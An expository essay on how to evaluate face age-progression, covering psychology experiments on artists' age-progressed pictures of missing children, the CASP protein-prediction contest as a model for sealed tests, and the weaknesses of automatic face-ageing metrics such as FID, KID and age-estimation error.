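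People who leave a study may differ from those who stay. A family may move away, or a teenager who has become ill may not want to be photographed. If illness also changes faces in ways that are hard to predict, the remaining sample will make the predictions look too good. The evaluator can compare the first photographs and records of the two groups, and give more weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, so the evaluator can also calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. If 100 people join a study, 60 return, and the predictions succeed for 30 of the 60, the success rate among those who returned is 50%. For all 100 people, it is between 30%, if every missing case would have failed, and 70%, if every one would have succeeded.

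The returned children in NCMEC's archive are also a biased sample. Some came home because somebody recognised them from the age progression, and a good likeness presumably made this more likely, so a test on this group would contain too many good pictures. An evaluator could limit this bias by looking separately at children who came home for reasons unrelated to the picture.

### Differences that look like ageing

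Two photographs of one person can differ in make-up, accessories, expression, pose and lighting as well as age (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2015, *Face Aging Effect Simulation using Hidden Factor Analysis Joint Sparse Representation*). Some of these effects are as large as the growth a test is trying to measure. The boys' nose widths quoted earlier imply growth of about 2% a year. Turning the head by 11 degrees makes a straight line across the face look about 2% shorter, which roughly cancels a year's growth.

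Another problem is that cameras change as people age. In a family album, the childhood pictures may be faded prints and the adult ones sharp digital files. A model trained on such albums can learn to sharpen the image when it ages the person, and this will improve its score on a pixel comparison.

Researchers who take their own photographs can control much of this. Young Face Aging kept the classroom lighting the same and asked the children for a natural expression. The BEZ study discarded recordings with facial expressions or glasses, along with a few irrelevant ones, leaving 2,476 of the 2,779. For old photographs, the best check is a pair of pictures of the same adult taken on the same day in different conditions. Ageing can't explain any difference between them. If such pairs have an average identity similarity of 0.8, a prediction that scores 0.7 against one adult photograph is much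 closer to the achievable limit than it appears.

### Narrow populations

A large collection can still contain very little information about some groups. Of the 55,608 photographs in MORPH's Album 2, 77% show people of African descent and 85% show men. Only 2,617 show women of European descent, and only 6% show people under 18. A method could fail badly on white teenage girls without visibly changing its average score.

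The evaluator should report results for each group, together with the number of people in it, because the number of photographs can be misleading. The toddler collection has 630 photographs but only 30 children. If a method succeeded for half of the children, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Dividing the children into boys and girls would leave about 15 in each group.

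### CASP

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins have been running sealed tests since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is fairly easy to find out, but measuring the structure takes an experiment. Every two years, the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, ask laboratories for structures they are about to solve or have not yet made public. The organisers release only the sequences, and research groups anywhere can submit predictions.

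For the seventeenth round, CASP (2026) began releasing targets at the end of April and closed the season in September. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures as the measurements come in. Assessors may not submit predictions in the part of the contest they judge, and participants may not contact them directly. A group that does not describe its method in an abstract gets no recognition. Groups may submit several structures for one target but mark one as their first choice. In one tally for this round, CASP (2026) counted 25,945 submissions, 5,668 of them first choices.

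The organisers also release information in stages. Many proteins work as complexes of several chains, and predictors first submit without knowing how many copies of each chain there are. They then get these numbers and can submit again, so the organisers can see how much the information helped. An evaluator of age progressions could likewise release the childhood photograph first and pictures of the parents later.

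Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories in the latest round. The team came first for single proteins, for complexes overall and for immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and then chooses among their answers. The supercomputer centre itself supplied the information, which gives rankings but not how accurate the best predictions were.

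Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the previous round, CASP16 in 2024, received more than 128,000 submissions from 110 groups, assessed on 101 targets. For single proteins, the main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the chain lies close to its measured position. The median for the best predictions was already above 90 in 2020 and hardly moved between 2022 and 2024. The true outcome is also a measurement, so its errors start to matter once predictions are good enough. The organisers think that most predictions are now about as close as errors in the experiments allow, and in three cases the comparison led an assessor to suggest improvements to the measured structure.

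Results for complexes were more mixed. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. For RNA, almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known. As with celebrities, a method can do well because it has seen something close to the answer. For the 2026 round, the organisers therefore looked for immune complexes and RNA targets without known relatives.

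The organisers also ran AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction program, as a baseline. In most categories the best group did only slightly better. Without that comparison, a group that had simply run AlphaFold could have taken credit for most of its accuracy.

CASP works because somebody is always about to measure a new structure, so predictions can be checked within months. Researchers who photograph the same children every year could do something similar. Before each session, they could release the earlier pictures and collect predictions of the new ones. A few weeks later, they would have outcomes that no model had seen. The first rounds would test only a year or two of growth, but a child who joined at four and stayed until eighteen would eventually allow a test over fourteen years.

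## Testing age-progressed faces on people

Psychologists have tested age progressions the way CASP tests protein structure predictions, but with far fewer cases. In the most detailed experiment on artists' age progressions, which had only eight cases, participants picked out the right adult much more often from an old photograph of the child than from the artist's age progression.

### How artists age a face

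Forensic artists use growth norms, which are average measurements of children's faces at each age. An artist who relied on norms alone would predict average growth for every child. Provenzano and colleagues point out that norms can predict a population well and still be very inaccurate for one child, since the skeleton of a boy of six can be as mature as is usual at seven.

Artists use information from the family to make the picture closer to the individual child. They ask relatives whom the child takes after, and request photographs of parents and siblings both at the age when the child disappeared and at the age the child would be now. If a five-year-old girl has her grandmother's nose and her mother's chin, the artist bases her adult nose and chin on theirs.

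An artist who gives a five-year-old boy his mother's jaw in an age-progressed portrait assumes that he will still resemble her when he is older. Relatives do look alike, and people who compare photographs of adults rate siblings as more similar than strangers. But Provenzano and colleagues also cite a study in which parents thought newborns of both sexes looked more like the mother, and saw more of the father as the child grew, especially in boys. The boy's resemblance to his mother may therefore soon fade.

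The artist then turns these guesses into a picture. In *Age Progression*, Devlin and Marks (2003) describe the standard technique of the time, which was to stretch the child's photograph by computer to allow for growth and then add features from siblings and parents. Colin McNally, who supervises NCMEC's imaging unit, says in *'We want to show who they are'* that his artists do mostly drawing and digital painting. They may paint over a photograph of the child or start from scratch.

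Other artists take features from photographs of strangers. For a test published in 2026, a forensic anthropologist searched copyright-free photographs for eyebrows, eyes, noses and mouths of the right shape, cut them out, adjusted the colours and blended the edges. Each feature looks photographic because it comes from a photograph, but the photograph is of someone else.

NCMEC's artists have also shown drafts to the child's parents for approval. McNally calls parents "the experts on their child", who may notice that the artist has left out a small scar or got the earlobes wrong. The parents are also judging plausibility, because they don't know what the child looks like now.

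NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* counts 187 age progressions made that year. It says they give the public "a more accurate picture" when an old photograph may be out of date, a claim that experiments can test.

### Targets, foils and old photographs

Raters may give an age progression five out of seven for its likeness to the grown person only because both show a fair-haired young man with a round face. They would then give the same score for its likeness to any other man of that description. Experimenters therefore also ask raters how much the picture resembles a foil, a similar-looking person of the same age. If the picture resembles the target no more than it resembles the foil, it gives viewers no more information about the target than a short description would.

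In *Can Undergraduate Artists With No Training in Forensic Art Produce Accurate Age Progressions?*, Erickson, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) explain how to choose foils. Ten people looked briefly at each target's adult photograph, then described the face as fully as they could. The experimenters kept the five most common terms and gave this description to 25 other people, who chose the best match from three photographs. The person they chose most often became the foil. Almost any picture will pass the test if the foil looks nothing like the target, and even a good one may fail if the foil looks almost identical to the target. Scores from experiments with different foils are therefore hard to compare.

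The test also needs a no-change baseline, which for a missing child is the last photograph, unaltered. The police already have that photograph, so an age progression is only worth making if it works better. A no-change baseline was easy to beat for the boys' jaws, but it is much harder to beat when the test is whether people can recognise a face.

### Eight volunteers at five, twelve and twenty

For their 2020 study, Provenzano and colleagues paid eight white adults, four of them women, $200 each for photographs of themselves and both their parents at ages 5, 12 and 20. Professional artists then drew 32 pictures, four versions of each volunteer at age 20. They started from the volunteer's photograph at 5 or the one at 12, with or without the parents' photographs, and a different artist made each of the four versions.

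The paper's abstract reports eight artists, but the method section reports four, each of whom drew all eight volunteers. Four is probably right, since the statistical comparison between artists also includes four. The results therefore depend on the skill of very few people.

In the first experiment, 102 psychology students saw each age progression once beside the target's photograph at 20 and once beside a foil's. They rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neither similar nor dissimilar.

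| Age progression | Likeness to target | Likeness to foil |
|---|---|---|
| From 12, with parents' photographs | 4.37 | 4.01 |
| From 12, without | 4.08 | 3.60 |
| From 5, with parents' photographs | 3.48 | 3.77 |
| From 5, without | 4.08 | 4.03 |

Pictures that started from age twelve looked somewhat more like the person the artist was trying to draw than like a stranger. Pictures that started from age five did not reliably look more like either one when the artist worked without the parents' photographs, and they looked more like the stranger when the artist used them.

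The second experiment was a forced-choice test. Each student saw one picture of a volunteer above two photographs of 20-year-olds, the target and a foil, and chose which of the two people the picture showed. The picture was an age progression, one of the two childhood photographs, or a current photograph. 487 students took part, about 70 for each of the seven kinds of picture.

Guessing gives 50% in this test, which makes weak results look better than they are. Suppose a student truly recognises a share k of the faces and guesses the rest. The student will be right on all of the first group and half of the others, so the proportion correct is

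p = k + (1 − k)/2

and therefore k = 2p − 1. This is a simplification, because a viewer can have a vague feeling that one face fits better, but it puts the results on a scale where guessing scores zero.

| Picture shown | Correct choices | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Current photograph | 92.7% | 85.4% |
| Photograph at 12 | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| Photograph at 5 | about 80% | about 61% |
| Old photographs, both ages | 84.2% | 68.4% |
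| Age progressions without parents' photographs, both ages | 60.4% | 20.8% |
| Age progressions with parents' photographs, both ages | 58.3% | 16.6% |
| Age progressions from 12, both versions | 65.1% | 30.2% |
| Age progressions from 5, both versions | 53.6% | 7.2% |
| Age progressions from 5 with parents' photographs | about 50% | about 0 |

After the correction, students recognised more than three times as many people from old photographs as from age progressions. They also did much better with a photograph of someone at age 5 than with a professional's age progression of the same person from 12 to 20. Their accuracy with photographs taken at 12 was not reliably different from their accuracy with current ones. Even a perfect age progression from 12 to 20 could have added only about five percentage points, because students were already good at recognising the adult from the childhood photograph.

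The students also said how sure they were. Provenzano and colleagues separately analyzed the answers that students thought were at least 90% likely to be right, since confident people are the most likely to call the police. Among these answers, students who saw old photographs gave an average of 1.4 more right than wrong across the eight faces, compared with between 0.4 and 0.5 more for students who saw age progressions.

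A low p-value here means that other students would probably rate these pictures in much the same way, but it gives little assurance that the results extend to other children's faces. This is because the analysis allows some pictures to get higher ratings overall, but treats the gap in ratings between target and foil as the same for every face.

If the advantage of one kind of picture over another varies between faces with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, its average over eight faces has a standard error of 20/√8, or about 7 points. The old photographs' lead of 24 to 26 points is too large to explain by an unlucky choice of volunteers. But the loss from using the parents' photographs at the age of five was only about 7 points, and another eight families might well show no loss. I would take the first result seriously and treat the second as a reason to test the use of parents'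 photographs again.

Provenzano and colleagues suggest that the artists did worse than an unaltered photograph because people seem to judge identity across ages by features that change little over a lifetime. A photograph preserves those features exactly, but an artist who redraws the whole face can get them wrong, and viewers then look for someone with a feature the real person does not have. This would also explain why an old photograph can be easier to recognise even when the length of the face in it is badly wrong.

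Provenzano and colleagues recommend that artists practise on people whose adult faces are on record but hidden until the drawing is done. In real cases, artists rarely find out how accurate their drawings were, because many of the children stay missing. If the researchers are right, artists should learn from this practice which features to leave unchanged.

### Looking out for a missing child

Choosing between two photographs on a screen is easier than noticing a missing child in a crowd. James Lampinen, a psychologist at the University of Arkansas, and his colleagues tried to make the test more realistic. The university's *Research Raises Questions About Age Progression Photographs of Missing Children* describes one of their first experiments. Participants imagined that four children had gone missing several years earlier, and later tried to find them among photographs of twelve-year-olds.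 They did better than chance whether or not they had seen age progressions from seven to twelve, and seeing them did not help.

*Depicting the Missing* (Lampinen, Miller and Dehon, 2012) again used age progressions from seven to twelve. Participants studied posters showing an old photograph, an age progression or a current photograph, and were told to look out for the missing children. They then sorted groups of children, including the missing ones, into teams. This imitates the situation of a shopper who saw a poster last week and is now thinking about something else. Current photographs worked best, and old photographs and age progressions did not differ significantly. The same was true with the real age progression of Jaycee Dugard.

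A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two kinds of picture work equally well, especially in a small experiment. Erickson (2016), in *Recognition Training for Faces Across Age Gaps*, reports that old photographs did marginally better than age-progressed pictures in the look-out task and equally well in an ordinary memory test. He also describes unpublished data, with many pictures by several professional artists, in which people who had studied old photographs were nearly 10% better at telling targets from others. This difference wasn't statistically significant either. The results point in much the same direction as the 2020 study, but the gap is far smaller. One possible reason is that memory limited performance, since a good likeness helps less when the viewer has half forgotten the poster.

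Posters often show both an old photograph and an age progression. In *Age-progressed images may harm recognition of missing children*, Charman and Carol (2012) showed participants an old photograph, an age progression made by an online program, or both, and then asked them to look for the missing person in a series of young adults' faces. Adding the age progression made participants less likely to recognise the right person and more likely to pick a wrong one, even though they could ignore it if it looked wrong (HuffPost UK, *Psychologists Suggest Deep Flaws in Latest Search Strategy for Madeleine McCann*, 2013).

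Charman and Carol's explanation is that viewers accept anyone who matches either picture, when they should look for someone who plausibly matches both. Requiring both matches should narrow the search. But if 50 people in a town look enough like the old photograph and a different 50 look enough like the age progression, accepting either match means that adding the second picture doubles the number of candidates.

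That explains the extra mistakes better than the missed targets. Someone who accepts a match to either picture should still accept everyone who matches the old photograph, including the real target. Recognition can fall only if the additional candidates keep the viewer from choosing the target, for example because the viewer settles on one face and stops considering the rest. This may happen less outside the laboratory, where many people see a poster and one person's mistake doesn't prevent another from calling. But the police have to follow up the calls, and they can miss a true sighting among a hundred false ones.

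The experiment is also weaker evidence about artists than about software, and the software is from 2012. Lampinen's group ran a similar comparison using an artist's age progression, which one poster showed beside the old photograph. Participants who studied that poster did no better than those who saw only the old photograph, but Erickson and colleagues, who describe Lampinen's study, report no harm from adding the age progression.

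### Artists compared with one another

When several artists age the same child's face, the differences between their drawings put a lower limit on their average error. If two artists draw noses that differ in width by 6 millimetres, their errors must average at least 3 millimetres. Evaluators can calculate this limit without knowing what the child grew up to look like. But agreement between artists doesn't guarantee accuracy, because artists who learned the same growth norms may all make the same mistake.

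In *When age-progressed images are unreliable* (Erickson, Lampinen and colleagues, 2016), eight artists age-progressed images of eight people across three age ranges, and 85 participants rated how similar the artists' versions of each person were. Participants rated the versions as most similar over the shorter ranges and when the experimenters hid external features such as the hair. Artists often have to guess the hair, as they did for Jaycee Dugard, but a stranger may rely heavily on it to recognize the person.

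Another way to find out what forensic training adds is to compare professionals with artists who lack it. For their 2023 study, Erickson and colleagues recruited four art students talented at portraits. Each student aged four of the volunteers from twelve to twenty, using photographs of the volunteer at twelve and of the parents at both ages, and agreed not to look up how faces grow. The professionals had at least four years' experience, and five of them had taken an 80-hour FBI course. Forty-two raters compared all the pictures with targets and foils, and 29 others judged the pictures themselves.

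| Average rating | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to target (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Likeness to foil (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 3.88 |
| Looks like a photograph (1 to 4) | 3.03 | 1.19 |

The professionals' pictures were far more realistic, but they looked no more like the people they depicted. They did look less like the wrong people (the foils), which should mean fewer false sightings when such pictures appear on posters. An evaluator who asked only about resemblance to the target would miss this advantage and conclude that forensic training has no effect on accuracy.

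Erickson and colleagues suggest that greater detail partly explains the professionals' advantage, but their own statistical model is evidence against this. Among the 48 pictures, the more photographic ones tended to get higher ratings for likeness to both the target and the foil, although neither link was statistically significant. If realism had any effect, it made pictures look more like people in general, not the target in particular. The professionals' advantage must come from something else, perhaps more definite decisions about the shape of the face.

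The size of that advantage is also uncertain. In the 2020 study, professionals' pictures that started from the age of twelve averaged 4.22 for likeness to the target, close to the 4.30 that Erickson and colleagues found. But they averaged 3.80 for likeness to the foil, compared with 3.17, so the gap was 0.42 instead of 1.13. Differences in the pictures or the foils could explain the smaller gap, or the students' sketches may have changed how raters used the scale.

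An earlier study by the same group, from 2015, falls between these results. Eight artists' pictures looked more like the targets than the foils, but their average likeness rating was only just above the middle of the scale. Ratings were higher for gaps of seven or eight years than for fifteen. All four studies probably used the same eight volunteers, since the 2023 study reuses those from 2015, and Provenzano and colleagues say they paid theirs for a series of studies. Although the four papers involve hundreds of raters, their results may be based on only eight faces.

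### A test at a conference

In *Forensic age progression for missing person investigations* (2026), Donato, Treglia and colleagues tested whether people could use age-progressed pictures to identify two women from Goldsmiths, University of London, in person. A forensic anthropologist had assembled the pictures from strangers' features. She worked from photographs of each woman at 5 and 15, and did not know what they looked like at 25. At a conference where both women were present, the researchers handed out the pictures and asked 105 people with no training in age progression to find them.

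For the first woman, 83 people (79.1%) named the right person, 4 named someone else and 18 gave no answer. For the second, 57 (54.3%) were right, 26 were wrong and 22 gave no answer. Among those who answered, 95% were right about the first woman and 69% about the second.

These results are much better than the students' in 2020, and the task was more lifelike. But nobody at the conference tried to identify the women from photographs of them at 15. In the 2020 study, students did almost as well with an eight-year-old photograph as with a current one, so a ten-year-old photograph might have equalled or beaten the age progressions. The success rates also depend on how many women of about 25 were in the building, which Donato and colleagues do not report. If there were only five, a loose likeness would have been enough to find the right one.

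Two subjects are also too few to tell why one was easier to recognise. Donato and colleagues suggest that her longer face and distinctive eyebrows helped, and that poor lighting in the other woman's childhood photograph made her harder to predict. They describe the work as a pilot and ask for larger studies.

### The case for age progressions

The best argument for age progression is that people have found missing children because of it. Aric Austin disappeared in 1981, at two months old. A federal investigator recognised an age progression of him on NCMEC's website, and he met his mother again at 22. Joseph Carson had been missing for four years when a customer in a car parts shop saw his age progression on a television monitor and realised that the boy and the man who had abducted him were in the shop.

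The number of such cases varies with the source and with what is counted. Devlin and Marks give NCMEC's figure as about 275 cases resolved by 2003. NBC Washington says the pictures have helped to recover more than 900 people since 1989. NCMEC says in *NBC Spotlights Cold Cases* (2025) that "hundreds of children" have been found because someone recognised a picture. Helping a recovery is a looser standard than causing it, and investigators who have just found a child have no particular reason to work out which picture was responsible.

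Even a modest count of recoveries proves that people can be recognised from an age progression, which no experiment has contradicted. It doesn't show whether the old photograph would have worked as well. For Aric Austin it very probably would not have, since a picture of a two-month-old baby gives an investigator very little to compare with a man of 22. For Joseph Carson, who disappeared at three and had been gone for four years, it might have. The count also leaves out failures. Nobody records the case of a teacher who passes a poster every day but doesn't recognise the pupil in her class because the artist drew the wrong chin.

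One NCMEC case shows how hard it can be to tell what an age progression's likeness contributed. Carlina White was 19 days old when a stranger took her from a New York hospital. At 23, suspicious of the woman who had raised her, she found a photograph of a missing baby on NCMEC's website, with an age progression that looked identical to her own child. A DNA test confirmed who she was. The picture clearly helped, but she was already searching, and the face she recognised in it was her child's.

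#### Publicity

A new picture also gives newspapers and broadcasters a reason to cover an old case again. Pam Schmidt, whose granddaughter has been missing since 1999, tells other families about this use. Australia's National Missing Persons Coordination Centre, in *Age progression*, describes the image as a new avenue for seeking publicity. Even if the likeness is poor, the coverage might prompt someone who knows what happened to come forward.

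The experiments don't test the effect of publicity, since every participant looked at a picture whether or not it was news. Publicity is a reason to release something new, but an unpublished childhood photograph or a short film might attract the same attention. A poor likeness also has a drawback that those alternatives lack. NCMEC has said that almost every new age progression brings in new leads, but Charman and Carol point out that many of these could be false recognitions. To find out, somebody would have to count how many leads were correct and compare them with the leads from an old photograph that received equal publicity.

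#### Longer gaps

The experiments cover gaps of up to 15 years and start no earlier than the age of five. NCMEC's artists often have to work with younger children or longer gaps. Trenton Duckett was two in his last photographs, and Richard Wilson's daughter had been missing for 47 years. Among cases from 2021 to 2023, NCMEC counted 117 children who came back after at least ten years. An old photograph must become less useful as the gap grows, so at some point an age progression might be more useful.

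There is no sign of this within the range tested in the 2020 study. When the starting age fell from twelve to five, the share of people recognised from the old photograph dropped from 76% to about 61% after correction for guessing. For age progressions it dropped from about 30% to 7%. A longer gap makes the photograph less informative for the artist as well as for the public, and in this study recognition fell more for the age progressions than for the old photographs.

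Older experiments with unaltered photographs suggest that strangers can match pictures of the same person taken many years apart more often than chance would predict. Erickson describes one from 1982, in which participants sorted pictures of 13 people at four ages. They matched 56% of the infants to the right young adult, where chance would give about 15%. Pictures from the years between made the task easier, because participants could use them to link the infant to the adult. In another experiment, from 1991, people compared high-school photographs with pictures taken about 25 years later. Strangers matched 33% of them and former classmates 49%, where guessing would give 10%.

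The old photograph may be hardest to improve on for adults, because facial proportions stay fairly constant for decades after age 20. Babies look more promising because so much of the face has yet to form, but that also gives the artist little to work from. Researchers would need to test whether the results for five-year-olds hold for babies before applying them to a missing baby.

#### People who know the face

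None of the participants in these experiments knew the targets, and people are bad at recognizing unfamiliar faces. Provenzano and colleagues cite a study in which participants sorted 40 photographs into piles, one for each person they thought was shown. The photographs showed only two people, but more than half of the participants made seven or more piles. Someone who knows a face well is much better at recognizing it across changes in lighting, angle and expression, and might also recognize it despite an artist's mistakes.

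This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the person most likely to recognise a missing child is often a neighbour or teacher who knows the child under another name. A teacher knows the child's present face well but may never have seen the earlier one, so an age progression could help her more than it helped the students. But familiarity may help just as much with an old photograph, as it did for the classmates, and the photograph may still work better than the age progression. A grandparent who knows only the child's old face may not need a picture at all.

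Missing children can also recognise themselves. Colleen Nick, whose daughter Morgan disappeared in 1995 at age six, hopes that Morgan will see one of the age progressions on television and call. A person who has no photographs from early childhood might respond more readily to a picture of an adult, but the experiments so far have not tested this.

### Designing a decisive trial

A better trial would need many more faces, which matter more than additional raters. With 200 subjects instead of eight, and the same assumed variation between faces, the standard error of the average difference would fall from about 7 percentage points to 1.4. The subjects should vary in sex and ethnicity, and their first photographs should range from infancy to adulthood, with gaps of five to forty years. That would show for which subjects and gaps, if any, the age progression outperforms the old photograph.

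The artists should work as they do on real cases, with photographs of parents, siblings and grandparents, and with the family's comments on a draft. Because the families would know what the subjects look like now, they would have to base their comments on old photographs and memories, or the trial should leave this step out. Each subject would need four posters: the old photograph alone, the age progression alone, both together, and a current photograph to show how well people could do if the prediction were perfect. A fifth poster could pair the old photograph with an average adult face of the right sex and age. If this poster worked as well as the one pairing the old photograph with the age progression, the benefit of the age progression would come from reminding people to look for an adult.

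Some viewers should be strangers, and others should know the subject as an adult, for instance as colleagues. No viewer should see more than one version of the same subject's picture. The missing person should be absent from many of the trials, because people who read a poster usually don't encounter the person on it. The researchers would count both correct and false recognitions, since a picture that makes people report more faces will increase both.

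Even this would leave out publicity, which can be tested only in real cases. Withholding age progressions from half of the missing children would be hard to justify to their parents. NCMEC could instead make two versions of each child's online poster, one with the age progression and one with only the old photograph, and show each visitor one version at random. Both versions would go out on the same day with the same announcement.

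Recoveries are rare, so they are difficult to compare. If tips from these posters led to 20 recoveries in a year, one version would have to account for at least 15 before luck became an unlikely explanation. With 60 recoveries over three years, 39 would be enough. False leads are much more common, so the trial could show within months whether age progressions produce more of them.

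## Checking the scores used for automatic face ageing

A trial on people takes months, but developers of ageing software want to know the same day whether a change to their program helped. They therefore rely on scores that a computer can calculate for thousands of faces. Most of these scores don't use the person's real older face, so a program can score well and still be very inaccurate about how individuals will look.

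*Face Time Traveller* (Kar, Ghadiya and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly all of the common scores. It introduces FaceTT, a diffusion model that takes a photograph and a target age, and compares it with three older programs, HRFAE, CUSP and FADING.

### Estimated age

An age estimator is a network that gives an age in years for any face. Developers run it on the generated faces and calculate the mean absolute error:

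MAE = (1/n) Σ |â(yᵢ) − tᵢ|

Here â(yᵢ) is the estimated age of generated face yᵢ, and tᵢ is the age the developer asked for. A program scores badly if it leaves a thirty-year-old looking thirty when the target is sixty. But it can score well even if the sixty-year-old it generates looks like a different person, because the score only compares ages.

Age estimators also make errors. Kar and colleagues used several programs to age 1,000 young faces to 60, then estimated the ages of the resulting faces with Face++, a commercial service. FaceTT's faces came closest to 60 on average. But Face++ gave real faces labelled 60 an average age of 65.14. (Another estimator assigned those labels, so the people's true ages are unknown.) If a program's faces looked just like the real ones, Face++ should put them at about 65 too. When the programs are ranked by closeness to 65.14 instead of 60, FADING moves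 from last place to second.

| Program | Average estimated age | Distance from 60 | Distance from 65.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTT | 62.05 | 2.05 | 3.09 |
| CUSP | 57.57 | 2.43 | 7.57 |
| HRFAE | 55.05 | 4.95 | 10.09 |
| FADING | 69.88 | 9.88 | 4.74 |

The estimates for real faces had a standard deviation of 4.86 years. If they follow a normal distribution, real faces would have a mean absolute error of about 5.9 years against a target of 60. A program with a smaller error produces faces whose estimated ages are closer to 60, on average, than those of real people. The score also penalises some correct predictions. If a woman will look fifty at sixty, a program that predicts her face accurately has an error of ten years.

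A fairer method is to estimate the ages of real faces as well and compare the two sets, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2019) did in *Learning Continuous Face Age Progression*. On pictures of celebrities, the estimated ages of faces generated for people in their thirties, forties and fifties averaged 40.5, 48.0 and 54.1 years, close to the 38.9, 47.0 and 53.8 for real faces. But the program made people in the oldest group age too uniformly. The estimates there had a standard deviation of 9.9 years for generated faces and 12.5 for real ones.

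The choice of estimator also affects the score. In *TimeMachine*, Mi, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran five estimators on the same 3,500 faces from their program, and the average error ranged from 3.1 to 8.8 years. TimeMachine ranked first under all five, but three different programs ranked second depending on the estimator. MiVOLO, which had also labelled TimeMachine's training pictures, gave the lowest error. On 10,000 of those pictures, the other four estimators differed from MiVOLO by an average of 4.6 to 5.2 years, so an error of 3.1 years is smaller than the usual disagreement between estimators about a photograph.

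### Similarity to the input photograph

To check that an aged face still shows the same person, developers usually calculate the identity similarity between the input photograph and the output. This catches programs that change the face into someone else's. But the easiest way to get a perfect score of 1 is to return the photograph unaltered.

Real faces change, so beyond a certain point a higher score means the program has aged the face too little. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MyTimeMachine* that recognition models depend strongly on age, which gives an advantage to programs that make small changes. HRFAE also had this advantage with human raters, getting the highest marks for preserving identity when Kar and colleagues asked 35 people to rate faces at six target ages. Kar and colleagues put this down to its "limited aging ability", since its outputs were often nearly identical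 to the inputs.

Very high scores can be misleading. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Face++ matched between 99.88% and 100% of aged faces to their own input photographs, at a threshold that would accept only one pair of strangers in 100,000. The oldest group was on average about 28 years older than the people in the inputs. Training directly rewarded the program for keeping its outputs close to the inputs, and the test confirms that it did. These figures don't measure whether the real people still looked like that 28 years later.

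### Distances between sets of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated faces with a set of real ones. A network trained to recognise objects turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. The evaluator calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for the real set (r) and the generated set (g), and then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

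where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. FID is low when the two sets have similar averages and similar variation.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², which is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions. For the boys' jaws, giving each boy the growth of a randomly chosen boy produces a perfect FID of 0. Giving each boy the best estimate for him produces 0.0012, because the estimates vary less than the real values do. The random draws therefore score better on FID, although their squared error is four times as large.

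FID doesn't measure whether each older face matches the right person. Shuffling the outputs, so that everyone gets somebody else's older face, doesn't change the score because the set still contains the same pictures. FID likewise doesn't penalise the generator that swaps thick and thin eyebrows.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same kind of features but compares pictures in pairs. It measures the similarity of two pictures with features a and b as

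k(a, b) = (a · b/d + 1)³

where d is the number of features. KID is the average of k over pairs of real pictures, plus the average over pairs of generated ones, minus twice the average over mixed pairs. Shuffling doesn't change it either. Its advantage is that two random samples of the same kind of picture have an average KID of zero, while FID comes out too high when the sets are small.

*Locally Controlled Face Aging with Latent Diffusion Models* (Alves dos Santos, Despois and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a small dataset can raise FID. The dataset had 6,000 faces, far fewer than the recommended 50,000. When the real photographs were split into two halves, the FID between them was 15.65. The paper's program scored 35.71 and an older one 45.94. Without the 15.65 baseline, a reader might attribute the whole 35.71 to the program's faults.

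The KID results for FaceTT are odd. When Kar and colleagues used the programs to generate faces aged 0 to 2, HRFAE missed the target age by 35 years on average. Yet its KID was 0.37, while the other three scored between 10.3 and 13.1. Kar and colleagues attribute HRFAE's low KID to how little it changes faces. This makes some sense, because a lightly edited photograph has few artefacts. But they also say they compared the outputs with real faces in the corresponding age group, and a set of adults should look very different from a set of babies. Either the features used to calculate KID respond much more to artefacts than to age, or the real faces in this comparison were not babies.

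### User ratings

Ratings measure accuracy only if the raters can see the true outcome. In one survey reported in *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017), 63 volunteers saw an original photograph, a face generated by the paper's program, and a real photograph of the same person in the same age group as the generated face. Of 3,208 votes, 48.38% were that the generated face and the real one showed the same person, 29.58% were that they did not, and the rest were unsure. In another survey, volunteers chose between the program's output and that of an earlier method without seeing the true outcome. The program won 52.77% of the votes and lost 28.99%.

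A face can win the second kind of vote by having better wrinkles. The first kind is closer to a test of accuracy, but it didn't include similar-looking strangers for comparison. If 40% of votes had also matched the generated face to such a stranger, 48.38% would be a poor result, and if only 5% had, it would be quite a good one. Yang and colleagues later summarised the finding as 48.38% of the aged faces passing verification by people, but the figure is a share of votes. The same votes could have come from nearly every face dividing the volunteers, or from about half of the faces convincing everyone.

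### The round trip

Kar and colleagues propose a score that needs no photograph of the older person. FaceTT ages a face from 40 to 60, for example, and then makes the result 40 again. ArcFace, a face-recognition model, compares the final picture with the original. If A is the step that adds years, B the step that removes them and f the recognition model, the score for an input x is

s(f(x), f(B(A(x))))

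This formula uses the older face A(x) only as an intermediate step and doesn't compare it with a real older face. If B undoes whatever A did, the score is perfect however wrong A(x) was. For example, A could lengthen every chin by three centimetres when ageing a face to sixty, and B could shorten it by the same amount. The eyebrow-swapping generator would also get a perfect score, since swapping twice restores the original eyebrows.

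FaceTT has an advantage on this test because it deliberately carries over the structure of the input face, so the older face still contains most of what the program needs to rebuild the younger one. Some programs are also trained to recover the original face after ageing or rejuvenating it, including the one by Alves dos Santos and colleagues and SAM, on which MyTimeMachine is based. This training can improve the score without making the older face more accurate.

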